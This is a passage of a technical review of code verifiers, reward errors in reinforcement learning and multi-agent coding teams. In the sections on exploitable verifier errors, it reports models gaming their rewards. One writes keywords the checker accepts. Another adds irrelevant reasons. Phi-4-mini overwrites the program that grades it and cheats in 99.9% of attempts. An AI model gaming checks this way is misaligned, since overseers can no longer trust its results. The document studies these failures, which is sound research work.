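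A system can also submit nothing when no candidate seems good enough. This helps only if a wrong submission is worse than none or another attempt is available. With one patch per issue on SWE-bench Verified, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there were no others to submit. Iyengar's planning method, which predicts results from a small labelled sample, used no threshold for one patch, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

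A threshold may also need adjusting when the generator changes. For 16 of 19 reward models on MATH-500, wrong answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those by an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

### When the highest score is a mistake

When a verifier accepts or rejects each program separately, making more attempts at a task does not change how reliable an accepted program is. Choosing the highest-scoring program, however, can become less reliable as the number of candidates grows, because it becomes more likely that the scorer will greatly overrate a faulty program, which is then chosen. Researchers call this over-optimisation of the score.

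Suppose 20% of candidates are correct and score 0.9, and 79% are wrong and score 0.3. The remaining 1% are also wrong but score 0.99. The highest-scoring of N candidates is correct if at least one of the N is correct and none scores 0.99. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.79^N. The table compares this with picking at random among candidates that score above 0.5.

| Candidates | Highest score is correct | Random pick above 0.5 is correct |
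|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 81% | 86% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% |

Both columns use the same scorer and differ only in the rule for using its scores. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a similar result from earlier theoretical work, in which the average quality of the top-scoring answer may stop improving as candidates are added, and a method based on rejecting candidates reduces the problem.

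The evidence for code is limited. Likelihood ranking and SWE-RM verifiers trained on little data sometimes did worse with more candidates. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou in which choosing the best of several answers by an LLM judge's score inflated that score much as training against the judge did, in both code and mathematics. The experiments on choosing patches for whole projects used at most 32 candidates per issue, so they provide little evidence about what would happen with hundreds.

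### Wrong patches that pass benchmark tests

Benchmark tests are imperfect verifiers too. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct patches. The benchmark's tests also accept wrong ones. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for about half of the benchmark's tasks. These tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents and lowered the leading score from 78.80% to 62.20%.

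Stronger tests can also unfairly reject correct patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests before the main evaluation and found 53 tasks with tests tied to particular behaviour of the human fix. They revised or removed those tests. If they missed any, the 19.78% figure would be too high.

Rajan's audit produced the widely quoted estimate that 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect patch. The estimate measures how often an attacker can find a wrong patch that passes, not how often ordinary agents submit one. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests that a repair must pass and the first 30 lines of the human fix, then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. One patch for Django, a web framework, applied encryption settings only to the exact file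 names in the test.

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, counted 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%). In the November version, Rajan compared the patches with the human fix and found that the attacker had reproduced it on three of these tasks, which lowered the count to 11 of 49 (22.4%). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey published in October, before the correction, gives the older figure.

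The result also depends on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. The table shows the share of tasks in which an accepted patch behaved differently from the human fix on at least one input tried, and the share in which it did so on an input mentioned in the issue.

| Attacker | Any input | Input mentioned in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
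| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the human fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stricter column is safer to rely on, because a patch that differs from the human fix elsewhere may be a valid alternative. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the figures may not hold for the other ten.

Rajan also checked the patches that leading models submit. On DeepSWE 1.1, language models reviewed 1,344 passing patches and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. This is a minimum, since 15 other suspicious patches remained undecided and the checks may have missed some faults.

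### Random errors in training

Developers also use verifiers to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where false positives have a different effect. The share of accepted programs that are correct depends on how often the generator succeeds. Learning depends more on the difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong programs:

J = t − f

For the verifier in the first example, J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on both the easier and the harder task. Only 16% of the programs it accepts on the harder task are correct, but a correct program is still nine times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so training can still push the model toward correct programs if the errors are random.

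*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by adding random errors to test results while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model learned when J was positive, made no progress when J was zero and got worse when J was negative. With J at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

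Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP. The model wrote a group of programs for each task, and the software sometimes reversed all of the group's test results. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the average score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Performance dropped sharply at 40%. Training on a reversed group pushes the model in the wrong direction, but the other groups outweigh it as long as they are clearly in the majority.

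Errors within a group did more harm. When the researchers reversed the results of 10% of individual programs, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They caution that an error rate alone does not show how useful a reward is.

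### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A verifier's error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to produce that feature, so the error becomes more frequent during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums of decimal numbers, since they could always compute the right answer. They made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word.

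When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output. Training can collapse in this way even if the verifier accepts very few wrong answers at the start. Systematic false rejections did less harm and mostly delayed learning, since the model could learn to avoid them.

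Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a similar difference when models had to give reasons for access-control decisions. One verifier failed to penalise irrelevant reasons, so the model added more of them. The model's score from that verifier ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Random errors in reading the reasons weakened training but did not lead the model to add irrelevant ones.

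Both experiments used artificial verifiers and tasks other than coding. Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct example from coding, in which the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its work. By the end of training, the model cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of LeetCode programming problems.

Ordinary gaps in tests may be harder to exploit. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the extra tests from MBPP+. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during 400 training steps.

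Of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 48% proved truly wrong on closer inspection. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, so the tests probably rewarded existing errors rather than introducing new ones. A larger model or longer training might give a different result.

Weak tests can also let wrong solutions into training data. Rajan examined 873 patches used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and other reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. One patch skipped the case that the test checked. Rajan did not measure how these examples affected the agent.

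### Checking the verifier itself

Developers can look for such errors before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and compared their results on the original and extra tests. The tasks with the most disagreement tended to be those that later rewarded the most wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote wrong programs to fool a simple verifier. At first it accepted 55% of them, in part because it counted printing the expected answer as a success. Requiring the function to return the answer reduced this to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero on the same programs.

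During training, the reward alone cannot reveal these errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by considering two situations with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The rewards and everything the model learns from them are identical in both, so no amount of training data can distinguish the two without some independent information about correctness. In the paper's experiment with a language model, checking a sample of the accepted answers and correcting the training accordingly led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers.

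## Self-collaboration: one model in several roles

A verifier can reject a faulty program but cannot repair it. In self-collaboration, copies of one model take different roles and both check the program and repair it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, tested this with a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester. The team's order of work came from the waterfall model, a traditional way of running software projects in which analysis, coding and testing follow one another, and a problem sends the work back a stage.

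### Roles and the shared blackboard

All three team members are the same model with the same weights. They differ only in the text each receives at the start, called a role instruction. It describes the team, the member's role and duties, and the user's request. The duties are as follows:

- The analyst splits the task into smaller parts and writes a high-level plan, leaving the details of the code to the coder.
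- The coder writes a program that follows the plan, and later revises it in response to test reports.
- The tester inspects the program and reports on whether it works and how easy it is to read and maintain.

The members exchange their work through a blackboard, a shared record of everything they have produced. The process has four steps:

1. The analyst reads the request and puts a plan on the blackboard.
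2. The coder reads the request and the plan, and writes a program.
3. The tester reads the program and writes a report.
4. If the report finds no problems, the team submits the program. Otherwise the coder revises it and the tester inspects it again. After four exchanges the work ends, even if the tester still has objections.

In symbols, the output of stage t is the text s that maximises

P(s | earlier outputs, role instruction, x)

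where x is the user's request. The software approximates this by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Since the weights never change, a role instruction cannot give the model new abilities. Dong and colleagues suggest that it draws out abilities the model already has, by narrowing the range of likely answers to those that suit the role.

### A tester that runs nothing

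Dong and colleagues wanted a method that needs no compiler or test cases, so the tester simulates testing without running the program. It reads the code, works out how the code would behave and writes the kind of report a human tester might write. The tester is in effect an LLM judge whose verdict goes back to the coder.

In one HumanEval task, the coder's first program contained this line:

```python
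lst = list(set(lst))
```

A Python set holds each value only once, so the line would turn `[4, 4, 7]` into a list with a single 4. The tester reported that the program might remove duplicates and fail in some cases, and recommended deleting the line. The coder deleted it, the tester found no further problems, and the work ended.

A reader who knows Python can spot this fault from one line. The fault in the perfect-square program is harder to spot, because the tester would have to think of an input such as 36 and follow the loop to its end. If the tester checked only the example in the instruction, it would approve the program.

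The tester can also spoil a correct program. Dong and colleagues examined the HumanEval tasks that the team failed and traced most failures to the coder. The failures they traced to the tester mostly involved exceptions. The tester recommended stricter handling of unusual inputs, despite instructions not to, and the revised program then stopped with an error where the benchmark expected a return value.

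### Results with GPT-3.5

The main experiments used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. The table compares a single call to the model with the full team, and its last two columns are calculated from the scores. CoderEval consists of functions from real projects, many of which depend on other code in the project.

| Benchmark | Single call (%) | Team (%) | Gain (points) | Relative gain (%) | Reduction in failures (%) |
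|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 74.4 | 17.1 | 30 | 40 |
| MBPP | 52.2 | 68.2 | 16.0 | 31 | 33 |
| CoderEval | 19.8 | 29.1 | 9.3 | 47 | 12 |
| APPS, interview problems | 6.8 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 57 | 4 |
| APPS, competition problems | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 183 | 2 |

The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of 29.9% to 47.1%. A relative gain is the gain divided by the starting score, so a low starting score inflates it. On the APPS competition problems, the team nearly tripled the model's score but still failed 96.6% of the problems. Ranking the benchmarks by relative gain gives the opposite order from ranking them by the reduction in failures.

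Relative gains also depend on whose baseline is used. *MapCoder* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2024) reports 48.1% on HumanEval from a single call to a later version of GPT-3.5. It lists the 74.4% from Dong and colleagues beside this lower baseline, which makes Dong and colleagues' relative gain look like 55%.

These were strong results in 2023. On HumanEval, the GPT-3.5 team beat both a single call to GPT-4 (67.6%) and Codex with CodeT (65.8%). Using GPT-4 as a team also raised its score, from 67.7% to 90.2%. But single models soon caught up. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, solved 82.6% of the stricter HumanEval+ without any ranking.

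### Which part does the work

Dong and colleagues removed roles from the team to measure what each contributed. Most of these tests used prompts with only the task description, without the function's header or any examples, which lowered the scores. An appendix repeats the comparison with the fuller prompts used for the main results. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Team | HumanEval, description only | HumanEval, full prompt | MBPP, description only | MBPP, full prompt |
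|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 45.1 | 57.3 | 47.5 | 52.2 |
| Coder and analyst | 54.9 | 73.5 | 54.8 | 65.3 |
| Coder and tester | 56.8 | 60.3 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| All three | 63.5 | 74.4 | 55.5 | 68.2 |

When the prompt contained only the description of a HumanEval task, the analyst and the tester helped about equally. With the full prompt, the analyst accounted for nearly all of the main reported gain. Adding the tester to the analyst and coder raised the score by 0.9 points, equivalent to one or two of the 164 tasks.

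On MBPP with only the task description, adding an analyst to the coder and tester reduced the share of tasks solved from 64.9% to 55.5%. Dong and colleagues point out that some MBPP tasks have unusual inputs and outputs, which the analyst's plan tends to replace with more conventional ones. They also suspect that the model had seen part of MBPP in training, in which case a coder without a plan might have reproduced memorized solutions.

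Running the code made little difference in this experiment. One version of the team ran the program on HumanEval's own examples and gave the results to the tester. This raised the HumanEval score from 63.5% to 64.6%, or about two more tasks solved, but lowered the score by about two points on an extended benchmark with many more tests per task. Islam and colleagues count fewer than three examples per task in HumanEval, so running them could reveal only some of the faults.

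Another comparison kept the analysis, coding and testing steps but removed the role-play, so the prompt asked for a plan without telling the model to act as an analyst. This version solved 60.0% of 160 tasks, compared with 64.4% for the version with roles, a difference of seven tasks. Since the coder alone solved about 45%, roughly three quarters of the improvement came from dividing the work into steps and the rest from the role-play.

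Most of the improvement came with the first exchange. The score on HumanEval was 45.1% with no exchange, 60.4% with at most one and 63.5% with up to four. The first gain combines the effects of planning and test feedback, because the 45.1% is for a coder with neither a plan nor a test report. With the plan alone, the coder solved 54.9%, so the first round of feedback probably added five or six percentage points and the later rounds about three.

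Revision without a plan or a test report made the results worse. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to improve its own code up to ten times, with no further guidance. It solved 55.5% of HumanEval and 45.7% of MBPP, compared with 57.3% and 52.2% from a single call. The model often changed code that had handled unusual cases correctly. A test report identifies a specific fault, and a favourable one ends the revisions before they can make the code worse.

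Self-collaboration also needs a capable model. Among the open chat models that Dong and colleagues tried, it began to help at about 7 billion parameters. In the Llama family, it helped more when the model had extra training on code, and generally more when the model had learned to follow instructions.

### Documents and conversations

Dong and colleagues mostly tested their team on single functions. Two other systems from 2023 gave copies of a model roles in a small software company and had them build whole applications, such as simple games.

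In *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), two copies of the model work on each subtask through conversation. One gives instructions and the other proposes solutions. Before answering, the second can ask for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library. The conversation ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged. Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase, which keeps the prompts short. Unlike Dong and colleagues' tester, ChatDev's tester receives error messages from running the code.

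Removing the role descriptions from ChatDev lowered its quality score from 0.3953 to 0.2212. The score multiplies the share of programs without unfinished sections, the share that run, and a measure of how similar the code is to the request. The share that run fell most, from 88% to 58%. None of these measures shows whether a program does what the user asked, so a game that is impossible to win can still score well if it runs, has no unfinished sections and has code similar to the request.

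*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaces free conversation between roles with documents in fixed formats. A product manager writes the requirements, and an architect turns them into a list of files, data structures and interfaces. A project manager then assigns the work, an engineer writes the code, and a quality engineer prepares tests. All documents go into a shared pool, which is like a blackboard except that each role takes only the documents relevant to it. A role starts work once the documents it depends on are ready.

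In MetaGPT, the engineer role writes and runs unit tests, then revises the code up to three times. With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, and running tests accounted for 4.2 percentage points of that.

Each system scored higher in its own developers' comparison. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, MetaGPT's programs scored 3.75 out of 4 for how well they ran, compared with 2.25 for ChatDev's. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, ChatDev's quality score was 0.3953, compared with 0.1523 for MetaGPT. The first comparison used only seven tasks, and the second relied on automatic measures that don't include correctness, so neither settles whether documents work better than conversations.

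### Tests from a separate copy

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticised Dong and colleagues' design because a tester that doesn't run the code can miss many faults. In their own system, AgentCoder, one copy of the model, the programmer, writes the code, and another, the test designer, writes tests from the task description alone. The tests must cover ordinary cases, unusual cases and large inputs. A Python script, the test executor, runs the program on the tests and returns any error messages to the programmer, for up to five rounds.

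The researchers measured the contribution of each part with GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Team | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Programmer reads the generated tests, but nothing runs | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Script runs only the tests in the task description | 64.6 | 69.3 |
| Script runs the generated tests | 79.9 | 89.9 |

The second row resembles simulated testing, because the programmer has to judge by reading whether its code would pass. On HumanEval, running those tests raised the score by another 16 points, while running only the examples in the task raised AgentCoder's score by less than four. The large gain required both writing new tests and running them. This also helps explain why a compiler added so little to Dong and colleagues' team, which ran only the examples.

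Using separate copies of the model to write the code and the tests also improved results. When one copy wrote the code and then the tests in the same conversation, 61.0% of its HumanEval tests were correct, and it solved 71.3% of the tasks. With separate copies, 87.8% of the tests were correct, and the team solved 79.9% of the tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a copy that has just left a special case out of its code will probably leave it out of its tests too.

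But the copies are not fully independent, even in separate conversations. An ambiguous task can lead both to the same mistake, which the tests will then miss, as happens with CodeT. The programmer may also break a correct program to satisfy the remaining incorrect tests.

### Recalled examples and several plans

For this reason, MapCoder uses no generated tests. It checks programs only on the sample inputs and outputs in the task, and puts most of its effort into planning. It works in five steps:

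1. A retrieval copy recalls several similar problems and writes out their solutions. It searches no database, so the examples come from the model itself.
2. A planning copy writes one plan for the new task from each recalled example and rates its confidence in each plan.
3. A coding copy turns the plan with the highest rating into a program, and the software runs it on the samples.
4. If the program fails, a debugging copy revises it with the help of the plan and the results, up to a fixed number of times.
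5. If it still fails, the coding copy starts again from the next plan.

On CodeContests, MapCoder raised GPT-4's score from 12.1% with a single call to 28.5% with up to three plans and three repairs per plan. MapCoder averaged 19 calls per problem and used about 35 times as many tokens as the single call, so this is not a comparison at equal compute.

When Islam and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval tasks, removing debugging lowered the score most. The full system solved 80% of the tasks. Without debugging it solved 66%, without planning 70%, and without recalled examples 76%. All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test used only about 50 tasks. If so, the recalled examples made a difference of two tasks.

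The faulty perfect-square program passes its only example, so MapCoder would submit it without debugging. To prevent the mistake, the copy of the model that writes the plan would have to specify that the result must be strictly greater than the input.

### Repair, debate and reranking

Self-collaboration overlaps with self-repair and debate, which organise the work differently. In self-repair, a model revises its own program in response to an error message or its own criticism, without separate roles. In debate, several copies of a model do the same job. Each answers the question, reads the others' answers and criticisms, and may revise its own answer.

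Systems often combine these methods with each other and with ranking. For example, the loop between coder and tester is a form of repair in which a separate copy of the model supplies the criticism. MapCoder ranks its plans before writing code.

Unlike a reranker, a team can revise the programs it first writes, but its members depend on each other's work. A reranker can pass over one bad candidate among ten, whereas the MBPP results suggest that a bad plan from the analyst affects everything the coder writes.

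### Roles in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems still divide the work among roles but have changed what the roles share. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which copies of a model act as managers, planners, coders, reviewers and testers. The copies usually share the project itself, including its files, tests and records of earlier runs. Each copy can check another's claim by running the code, which a blackboard of plans and reports does not allow.

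When agents share files, two of them can make changes that conflict in meaning, a problem Fu and colleagues list among the field's open questions. Suppose one agent changes a function to return a price in cents, while another writes code that expects dollars. The edits affect different files, so the merge software will report no conflict, but the program will charge the wrong amount.

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) gives several jobs back to a single agent, which explores the project, writes tests for a missing function and only then writes the function. The name refers to test-driven development, in which human programmers work in the same order. The agent runs the tests and may revise the code, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. In AgentCoder, by contrast, only the programmer agent is asked to make changes, even when a test is at fault.

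AgentCoder keeps the code from influencing the tests by never showing it to the test designer, while TDD-Agent writes its first tests before any code exists. TDD-Agent's later revisions weaken this separation, because an agent that can edit both could change a correct test to match faulty code. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, however, the tests generally improved over the rounds of revision. More of them agreed with the project's real code, and they detected more of the faults that the researchers had planted in it.

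The evaluation compared TDD-Agent with mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that works through a command line, on 455 functions from eight Python projects. The table shows the percentage of functions that passed the projects' own tests.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | TDD-Agent, 5 rounds | TDD-Agent, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.3 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.2 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
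| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.3 |

With five rounds, TDD-Agent used between 7% fewer and 10% more input tokens than mini-SWE-agent, so extra input does not explain its lead. Writing tests first also helped slightly when the tests were not run. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini solved 70.0% of the problems when prompted to write tests before code, and 67.4% when prompted to use ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Writing a test makes the model commit to an exact output for a given input, so it can serve some of the same purpose as an analyst's plan.

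Dong and colleagues' system stopped when the tester had no more objections, whereas TDD-Agent lets the model decide when to stop. DeepSeek-V3.2 often kept working after its program had passed its own tests, and it gained the most from further rounds. Qwen3-Coder sometimes stopped while its program was still failing its own tests.

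## Whether a team does better than one agent at the same cost

Plans, test reports and revisions use tokens that a single agent could use for longer work or further attempts. A team is therefore worth using only if it solves more tasks than one agent given the same number of tokens. The argument that it will do so assumes that dividing a task makes each part easier, that a separate reviewer notices faults the author missed, and that the messages between agents preserve what the next agent needs to know.

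### Why a single call is a misleading baseline

Dong and colleagues' agent team and MapCoder both beat a single call, but they also used many more tokens, so these results don't show that a team does better than one agent given the same number of tokens. Suppose one call solves 45% of tasks, while a team that makes five calls per task solves 60%. If every call had an independent 45% chance of success, five separate calls would produce at least one correct program 95% of the time (1 − 0.55⁵).

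Real tasks differ from this because they vary in difficulty. If a model solves half of the tasks 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average is still 45%, but five calls contain a correct program for only 70% of the tasks. If it always solves 45% of the tasks and never solves the rest, further calls add nothing. Codex solved 77.5% of HumanEval within a hundred attempts per task, but would have solved practically all of it if its attempts had been independent.

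A selector is still necessary, because a user who picks one of the five programs at random still scores 45%. In the example with 70% coverage, a selector would need nearly 60% of the possible gain over random choice to match the team. Some of the selectors in earlier sections achieved that, but many did not. A fair comparison is therefore the team's score against the Best@k of a single agent with the same budget.

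### Repairing a program or writing a new one

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared self-repair with writing the same total number of programs from scratch. In self-repair, when a program failed its tests, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new version. The researchers used the full tests for both methods and counted a task as solved if any program passed, so neither needed a selector.

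With GPT-4 on 300 APPS tasks, writing ten programs and repairing each failure once solved 5% more tasks, in relative terms, than writing 20 fresh programs. Writing two programs and repairing each up to ten times solved 3% fewer tasks than writing 22 fresh programs. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that one is nearly right, and repeatedly repairing a bad program adds little. Measuring compute in tokens instead of programs gave the same trends.

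GPT-4's repairs were limited by its explanations of what was wrong with the code. Sixteen human programmers wrote explanations for 40 faulty GPT-4 programs, and 52.6% of GPT-4's repair attempts succeeded with these, compared with 33.3% with its own explanations. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones, and GPT-4 never expressed uncertainty. Weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model wrote the explanations, which suggests that a team gains more from a better tester than from a second copy of the coder. All of these models date from 2023, and newer ones may diagnose faults much better.

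### Dividing the work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the average results of eight models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Issues solved (%) |
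|---|---|---|
| Single agent | | 52.2 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs agents that can also talk to each other | 51.1 |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns the work and combines the results | 50.6 |
| Decentralized | Agents discuss the task until they agree | 49.4 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and the software joins their outputs | 44.4 |

Each model attempted only 20 issues, so the first three teams trailed the single agent by two to five of about 160 attempts. The independent team did clearly worse, but it had no selector, and the software joined its outputs without comparing them. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what ranking the same attempts would have achieved. The teams may also have used more tokens than the single agent, since the paper reports an overhead of 58% to 515%, in which case they failed to beat it despite having a larger budget.

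Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is imprecise because it is the ratio of two coefficients in a statistical model, and one of them, the effect of the number of agents, is 0.040 with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.074 to 0.155). The coding results also fit the rule only partly. A single agent solved 34.4% of Terminal-Bench, well below the threshold, but the centralized team solved 27.8% and the independent team 35.0%.

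The largest effects in the study came from tasks other than coding. A centralized team raised the score on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, all four teams did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could see both, and only the third agent did necessary work. Fixing a bug often resembles the Minecraft tasks, because the right edit depends on what the agent has just learned from the code.

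*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a team on the larger job of writing a whole Python library from a description. Several architects draft competing designs, and a chief technical officer turns the best one into a contract that lists the files and their interfaces. Developers then write the files, and a quality assurance (QA) agent runs tests and sends back failures. All the agents use the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table compares results on 104 libraries, with five attempts at each.

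| Method | Median computing time (node-hours) | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.8 | 33.34 |
| Single agent, matched time | 29.8 | 45.80 |
| CodeS (plans in layers), matched time | 29.8 | 46.06 |
| CodeTeam | 30.0 | 48.25 |

The single pass produced about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit for one call, so it could hardly have written a whole library. CodeTeam scored almost 15 points higher than the single pass but only 2.45 points higher than the single agent with equal computing time, so about five sixths of its apparent advantage disappeared in the second comparison. Wang and colleagues report no significance test for the 2.45-point lead. No method passed every test for any library.

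A two-agent team did better than a single agent in *OpenCollab* (Hsu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which ran both on the same software with the model GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Two agents (%) | Cost per task, one agent | Cost per task, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 63.2 | 68.9 | $0.41 | $0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 79.8 | 83.1 | $0.19 | $0.77 |

The result on SWE-bench Pro is the best evidence for teams at nearly equal cost. The team cost 15% more than the single agent, which would not have paid for a second attempt. The scores imply that the team solved 11 more tasks out of 193, but OpenAI considers about 30% of the benchmark's tasks broken. On Terminal-Bench, the team solved only three more of the 89 tasks, and its cost would have paid for four attempts by the single agent. On DeepSWE, the team solved 65.5% of the tasks, almost ten percentage points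 more than the single agent.

Hsu and colleagues also found that agents set up as a team often did not work as one. The lead agent might solve the task alone, or use up the budget before handing anything over. Depending on the settings, the agents followed the declared arrangement in 47.2% to 97.2% of runs. Counting only the runs with real teamwork would not correct for this fairly, because agents tend to ask for help on harder tasks.

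Whether a team does better can also depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) generates programs together with proofs that they are correct. Dividing this work into subgoals for several agents did significantly better than using a single agent when the model was Gemini 3, but worse when it was Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. Single agents were especially efficient when the budget was small.

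*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) appears to show the opposite for small budgets, though it tested questions that require combining several facts, not coding. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 100 reasoning tokens, the team answered 46.2% correctly and the single agent 33.3%. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55.1% to 50.7%. The team's lead at 100 tokens may be due to how the experiment counted tokens, because the limit did not cover visible text and the team wrote almost four times as much of it as the single agent.

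### A catalogue of failures

To find out why teams fail, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, not all of which involved coding. Six experts helped to develop a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

- faults in the system's design, such as an agent that ignores the task's instructions
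- misalignment between agents, such as one that ignores another's input
- faults in checking the work or deciding when to stop

The researchers applied the taxonomy to 1,642 records. In the breakdown that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reproduces, misalignment accounted for 32.3% of the failures. The most common specific failures included disobeying the task specification (11.8%) and wrongly approving faulty work (9.1%).

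Some of these failures are easy to correct. Clearer role descriptions raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4% with the same model. The taxonomy has no single-agent control, and a single agent can also ignore instructions or stop too early. The failures most relevant to the case for teams are those in reviewing and passing on work.

### What a separate reviewer adds

On a subset of 24 libraries, removing the QA agent's tests and repairs from CodeTeam lowered the share of tests passed by 7.2 points, more than any other change. This supports the idea that review helps, but a single agent can also run tests and repair its own code. Results like AgentCoder's, in which a copy of the model that had not written the code produced more accurate tests, are stronger evidence for using a separate reviewer.

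However, copies of one model can misunderstand a task in the same way. Suppose the analyst reads "the first perfect square greater than n" as "at least n". The coder then writes `<` where the task needs `<=`, and the tester expects 36 for the input 36. The program passes the test, even though the correct answer is 49.

Reviewers also approve work too easily. CodeTeam's QA agent accepted 282 of 520 libraries. The accepted libraries passed 55.2% of the benchmark's tests on average, compared with 40.0% for the rejected ones, so the agent's verdicts were somewhat informative. But no library passed every test, so all 282 that it accepted were faulty or incomplete.

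The opposite mistake can lead the coder to break a correct program, for example by changing `<=` to `<` because the tester wrongly expects 36. This could not happen in the self-repair experiments, because repair stopped once a program passed the benchmark's tests. A team that relies on its own tests or on a reading of the code lacks that protection, and with judges as strict as those in Jin and Chen's study, it would often risk breaking correct programs.

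### What gets lost between agents

An agent working alone can consult everything it has read and done that fits into its context (the text a model can take in at once), while a team has to compress that history into messages. Cemri and colleagues describe a supervisor that told a second agent to log in with an email address. The second agent learned from the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it used the email address anyway without reporting this, and the login failed.

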